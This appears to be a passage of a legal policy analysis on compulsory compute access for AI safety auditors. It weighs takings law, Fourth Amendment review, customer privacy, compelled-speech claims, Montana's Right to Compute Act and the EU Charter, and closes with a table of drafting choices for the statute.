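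An AI audit is harder to classify because it uses up valuable computing time. That alone doesn't make it an appropriation. The pesticide law that the majority cited lets inspectors take samples, which are property the owner doesn't get back. Chip-hours spent testing the owner's own model are similar, since the auditor can't examine the model properly without running it.

The comparison fails if the auditor uses a cloud provider's chips to test Llama, because the auditor only needs a computer and isn't inspecting anything the provider made. A food inspector's power to taste a restaurant's soup doesn't include using its kitchen to test soup from somewhere else.

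The fixed quota of 1 million chip-hours a year is also a problem because it looks more like the raisin reserve than an inspection, in which the inspector takes only what the test needs. If the outside auditor needs 133,000 chip-hours, the statute should require the owner to provide only that many.

Congress could try to use the permit exception by requiring a licence to release the most capable models. Developers would argue that selling a product is an ordinary freedom, so permission to do it isn't a government benefit. That argument worked for the raisin growers in *Horne*. The government had compared raisins to pesticides, and Chief Justice Roberts replied, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is more like the pesticide, but a court might not consider every large model dangerous.

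The amount of compute would still have to be proportionate. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) held that conditions set by legislation must also pass this test, though the Court left open how closely a general rule must fit each owner. It would be hard to defend setting the same quota for an owner with 100,000 chips and one with 1.7 million, regardless of what models they release. Requiring a set amount of compute for each major model release would fit better.

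### What the owner would be owed

At $3 per chip-hour, the rate assumed for the three recurring cases, the statute's 1 million chip-hours are worth $3 million a year. If the statute applied to ten owners, the government would owe them $30 million a year. A single audit of 133,000 chip-hours would cost the government about $400,000.

The parties might disagree about which price to use. Suppose the owner's biggest customers pay $2 under long contracts, while newcomers pay $3. The owner would ask for $3 million and the government would offer $2 million. The owner could cite *United States v. General Motors* (1945). The army had taken over part of a Chicago warehouse that the company held on a long lease, and the Supreme Court based compensation on what a temporary occupier would pay rather than on a share of the long-term rent. Courts don't usually add profits lost because a product launched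 late.

If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the government could argue that it owes much less compensation. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the Supreme Court measured compensation by the owner's loss, which in that case was zero. If a chip and its cooling use 1.2 kilowatts and electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 1 million chip-hours cost the owner $120,000 in power. But this argument requires that the owner couldn't have rented out the chips, which is unlikely when compute is scarce.

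A developer that leases its machines can also claim compensation, because a lease is property. It should get most of the money, since it loses the use of the chips while its cloud provider still collects the rent.

If an audit delays a customer's computing job, the government would probably not have to compensate the customer. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), a company lost a profitable contract for steel when the government requisitioned the mill's output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. A startup that loses its chips to a priority order would face the same obstacle.

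A court might not block the law even if Congress included no compensation for owners. Owners can usually sue the federal government for compensation, and courts rarely stop a taking when that remedy is available. Congress would then have made the government liable without deciding who should bear the cost. It could cover that cost with a general tax on large data centres.

### Trade secrets

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property that the government can take. If an auditor leaked a frontier model's weights, the developer could lose far more than $3 million.

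Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so using or publishing data from those years in breach of that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978, the law set out how the agency could use and disclose companies' data. Companies that submitted data after that accepted those terms in return for registration, so they had no takings claim.

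An access law should therefore state exactly what auditors may see and what they may publish. Advance notice might not be enough by itself to avoid a taking, because selling a product arguably isn't a government benefit. A Massachusetts law once required tobacco companies to hand over their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held that this was a taking, even though the companies knew the rule and could have stopped selling cigarettes there.

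Showing a secret to an auditor does much less damage than publishing it. Under *Monsanto*, an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no duty to protect it. If every auditor has that duty, the developer keeps its secret. Federal officials can go to prison for leaking trade secrets, but that law may not cover private auditors, so an access law should impose a similar penalty on them. It should also require the weights to stay on the developer's machines.

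### Can auditors start without a hearing?

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches, and an auditor who uses government power to inspect a developer's private systems is very likely conducting a search. The draft statute is weakest here because it lets auditors start as soon as they ask.

Los Angeles had a similar rule for hotels. Police could demand to see a hotel's guest register at any time, and an owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four because it gave hotels no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they could be punished for refusing it.

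Closely regulated industries get less protection. The Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining, and running car scrapyards. Hotels didn't qualify, because running one poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare. Even in a closely regulated industry, an inspection must serve a substantial government interest and be necessary, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion.

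A frontier developer could plausibly belong on this list one day, given what its models can do. But the first American laws on frontier safety are only about a year old, and the Court has usually looked for a longer history of close regulation. A cloud provider is more like a hotel, since it rents space to strangers and mostly doesn't know what they do there.

The safer choice is to give owners the review that *Patel* required. The auditor could send a written demand, and the owner could have ten days to object to a judge, who would rule within another week. Meanwhile, the owner would have to preserve the model and its logs. A delay of up to 17 days is tolerable for an annual audit. In an emergency, such as an AI agent attacking a hospital, officials could rely on the existing exceptions for urgent searches.

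A hearing would also help with the takings problem, because a search that complies with the Fourth Amendment doesn't take the owner's right to exclude.

### The privacy of other customers

A cloud provider's customers have rights of their own. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines what happens when a law makes providers report how customers use the providers' machines.

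The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to a company that searches customers' files for its own reasons, but it can apply if the company is searching for the government. Appeals courts use different tests to decide when that is the case, and most of the cases involve images of child abuse. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google had a legal duty to report images it knew about but no duty to look for them, so it wasn't the government's agent when its software found some. Lu concludes that a provider could safely report dangerous training it already knows about. The big providers don't appear to search customers' training data now. If a law required them to, a court could well treat them as government agents.

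The researcher who rents computing power asks Llama for malware, so the provider's software might flag her transcripts and send them to the authorities before any employee reads them. Lu reports that appeals courts disagree about whether officials then need a warrant to open a flagged file. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, required one in a case about images that Google's software had flagged, while the Fifth and Sixth Circuits did not in similar cases.

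Constitutional protection also depends on the kind of data. Lu thinks customers probably have no Fourth Amendment protection for records of how much compute they bought and when they used it, because providers collect these for ordinary business reasons. Customers have a much stronger claim to privacy in encrypted models and training data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer "confidential computing", which hides data from the provider even while a chip is processing it.

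A provider may therefore be unable to show an auditor a customer's model. The statute should direct demands for the model to the developer, who has the keys and can object. If the auditor needs only chips, the provider can supply an isolated server without exposing anyone else's data.

Lu is less certain whether customers consent to a search by accepting a provider's terms. Courts have disagreed about whether the terms are decisive. Congress shouldn't base an audit law on this kind of consent, because most customers never read the terms.

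### Does serving an auditor count as speech?

The First Amendment stops the government from making people express a message they reject. A cloud provider might argue that hosting an experiment involving malware, or one designed to embarrass its biggest customer, would associate it with work it dislikes.

A First Amendment challenge to such a law would rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts for its main feed, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state can't override those choices just to get a better balance of views.

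Renting out a server has little in common with editing a feed, because the provider doesn't arrange its customers' jobs into anything the public sees, and nobody would think AWS endorses a transcript it can't read. The closer precedent is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which law schools objected to a law that made them admit military recruiters or lose federal money. The Court held that hosting interviews wasn't speech by the schools, which remained free to criticise the military. A provider could likewise say publicly that it disagrees with the auditor.

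A developer has a better free-speech argument than a cloud provider, because it trains its model to answer in particular ways and could call the answers its own expression. Letting an auditor query the existing model in private hardly interferes with that expression, but ordering the developer to train a version without safeguards would interfere more. Lu similarly argues that forcing a provider to write an encryption "backdoor" would make it contradict its public promises about privacy. On this view, such a law would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and one requiring a backdoor into every account would fail.

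Critics reply that code that only makes a machine work isn't expression. Apple raised the free speech argument in 2016, in one of its disputes with the FBI over unlocking iPhones, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never ruled on the question. A careful statute would avoid the dispute by letting auditors use test versions the developer has already made and switch off filters that can already be switched off.

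Reporting duties carry a smaller risk. Courts usually let the government require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial commercial information, such as how many chip-hours an auditor received. Lu thinks a rule that made providers judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously would face a stricter test. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An access law should therefore leave judgments about malicious use to the auditor.

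### Montana's right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) could make compulsory access harder to impose in that state. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The act requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass in US constitutional law.

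The Act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public, which the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples: risk plans for critical infrastructure that AI controls, fraud, harmful deepfakes, and nuisances from data centres. The list doesn't include safety audits, but it isn't exhaustive. An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature accepted only interests in public health or safety, but the final version drops those words.

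The Act protects both owners and researchers, but only against the government. It covers any state or local measure that limits the usual or intended uses of computing resources by their owner or the owner's "invitees". A customer who rents a server is probably an invitee. If a Montana agency banned malware research on rented machines, a researcher renting one could argue that the ban had to pass the test. The Act wouldn't help her if AWS refused to rent her the server, because AWS isn't a government body.

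If a Montana agency ordered an owner to admit an auditor, the owner could argue that the order restricts its own use of the chips. The auditor couldn't reply that refusing access restricts the audit, because an auditor becomes an invitee only once someone invites them. The agency would then have to show that it could not run the test in a less restrictive way. That should be possible for an unreleased model that exists only on the developer's machines. It would be very difficult for a test of Llama, because the agency could rent chips from a willing supplier.

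The Montana Act doesn't override federal law, so it couldn't stop an access law passed by Congress. It also can't stop Montana's legislature from later passing a law that clearly requires access. The Act claims to express rights in the state constitution, but courts decide what the constitution means. It will therefore mostly restrain agencies, cities and counties. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) places it in a chapter on state agency actions affecting private property. The Act creates no penalty or procedure for suing, so it isn't obvious how a researcher would enforce it.

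ALEC, a conservative group that drafts model bills for states, has a *Right to Compute Act* with nearly the same test and definitions as Montana's law. The model bill's findings base the right only on property, while Montana's also mention free expression. This slightly favours owners, because a researcher who rents a server has a weaker claim to property than to expression.

Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, argue that these laws protect researchers and small companies from having to ask permission. They object to rules based on computing power, including the thresholds in California's vetoed SB 1047, and want governments to regulate harmful conduct instead. They describe bills in Ohio and South Carolina that follow Montana's approach. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* mentions another in South Dakota. New Hampshire's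 bill failed to become law in 2026 and went to further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026).

Their argument has some force for the researcher who rents computing power, because she has good reason to fear a licence requirement. But her most likely obstacle is a cloud provider's acceptable use policy, and a right that applies only against the government does not restrict that policy.

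### The EU Charter

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to run a business in Article 16 and property, including intellectual property, in Article 17. Under Article 52, a law can limit either right if it respects the right's essence, serves a recognised public interest and is proportionate. Article 17 requires fair compensation when the state deprives someone of property, but lets the law regulate how owners use it.

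*Sky Österreich* (2013) shows how far legislators can go. Sky had bought the exclusive right to show Europa League football in Austria. An EU directive let other broadcasters use short extracts in the news for no more than the extra cost of providing access. Sky had been charging the public broadcaster, ORF, €700 a minute. Austria's regulator cut the fee to zero because giving ORF access to the satellite signal cost Sky nothing extra.

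The Court of Justice upheld the directive. Sky couldn't rely on Article 17, because it had bought its rights after the directive came into force and knew about the limit. The directive restricted Sky's freedom to run a business only narrowly, and the public's interest in information justified the restriction. Extracts could last no more than 90 seconds, could appear only in general news programmes, and had to name their source.

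An EU version of the access statute could copy these limits by covering only safety tests and capping the time each one takes. The main difference is payment, because an auditor's job can keep a paying customer off the chip, whereas ORF's extract left Sky's signal intact. Even if the law reimbursed only extra costs, a busy owner could fairly count lost rent among them, so the bill might be close to the American $3 million. An owner with idle chips might get little more than the $120,000 for electricity.

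A European court would also give less weight to whether the auditor had physically occupied anything and would ask whether the burden was proportionate, and 0.11% of a large owner's capacity is a small burden. The owner would still need protection from arbitrary inspections. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation when competition officials inspected a bakery company without a court's permission and the company had no effective review of the inspection afterwards.

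### Redrafting the statute

| Drafting choice | Objections it meets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the short-term rental price | Uncompensated taking of chip-hours; most of the EU property objection | Loss of trade secrets |
| Test only the safety of the owner's own models, using no more chip-hours than each test needs | Appropriation disguised as inspection; a Montana-style demand for narrow tailoring; EU proportionality | Researchers who need chips to study someone else's model |
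| Keep weights on site, isolate the tests, and punish auditors who leak | Taking of trade secrets; customers' privacy | A stolen model can't be recovered |
| Let the owner object to a judge before the audit starts | Unreasonable search | A delay of two or three weeks |
| Use existing models and filter switches, and leave opinions to the auditor | Compelled speech | Tests that need a specially trained version |

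Paying the owner is the most important change, and at $400,000 an audit it is affordable. Limiting the law to a narrow purpose would hurt safety research the most, because it excludes the researcher who wants to rent computing power. Congress could help her with a separate rule requiring cloud providers to rent to qualified researchers at the list price, which is easier to defend because those businesses are already open to the public. It could also give her $8,000 to rent from any willing provider, which raises none of these objections.
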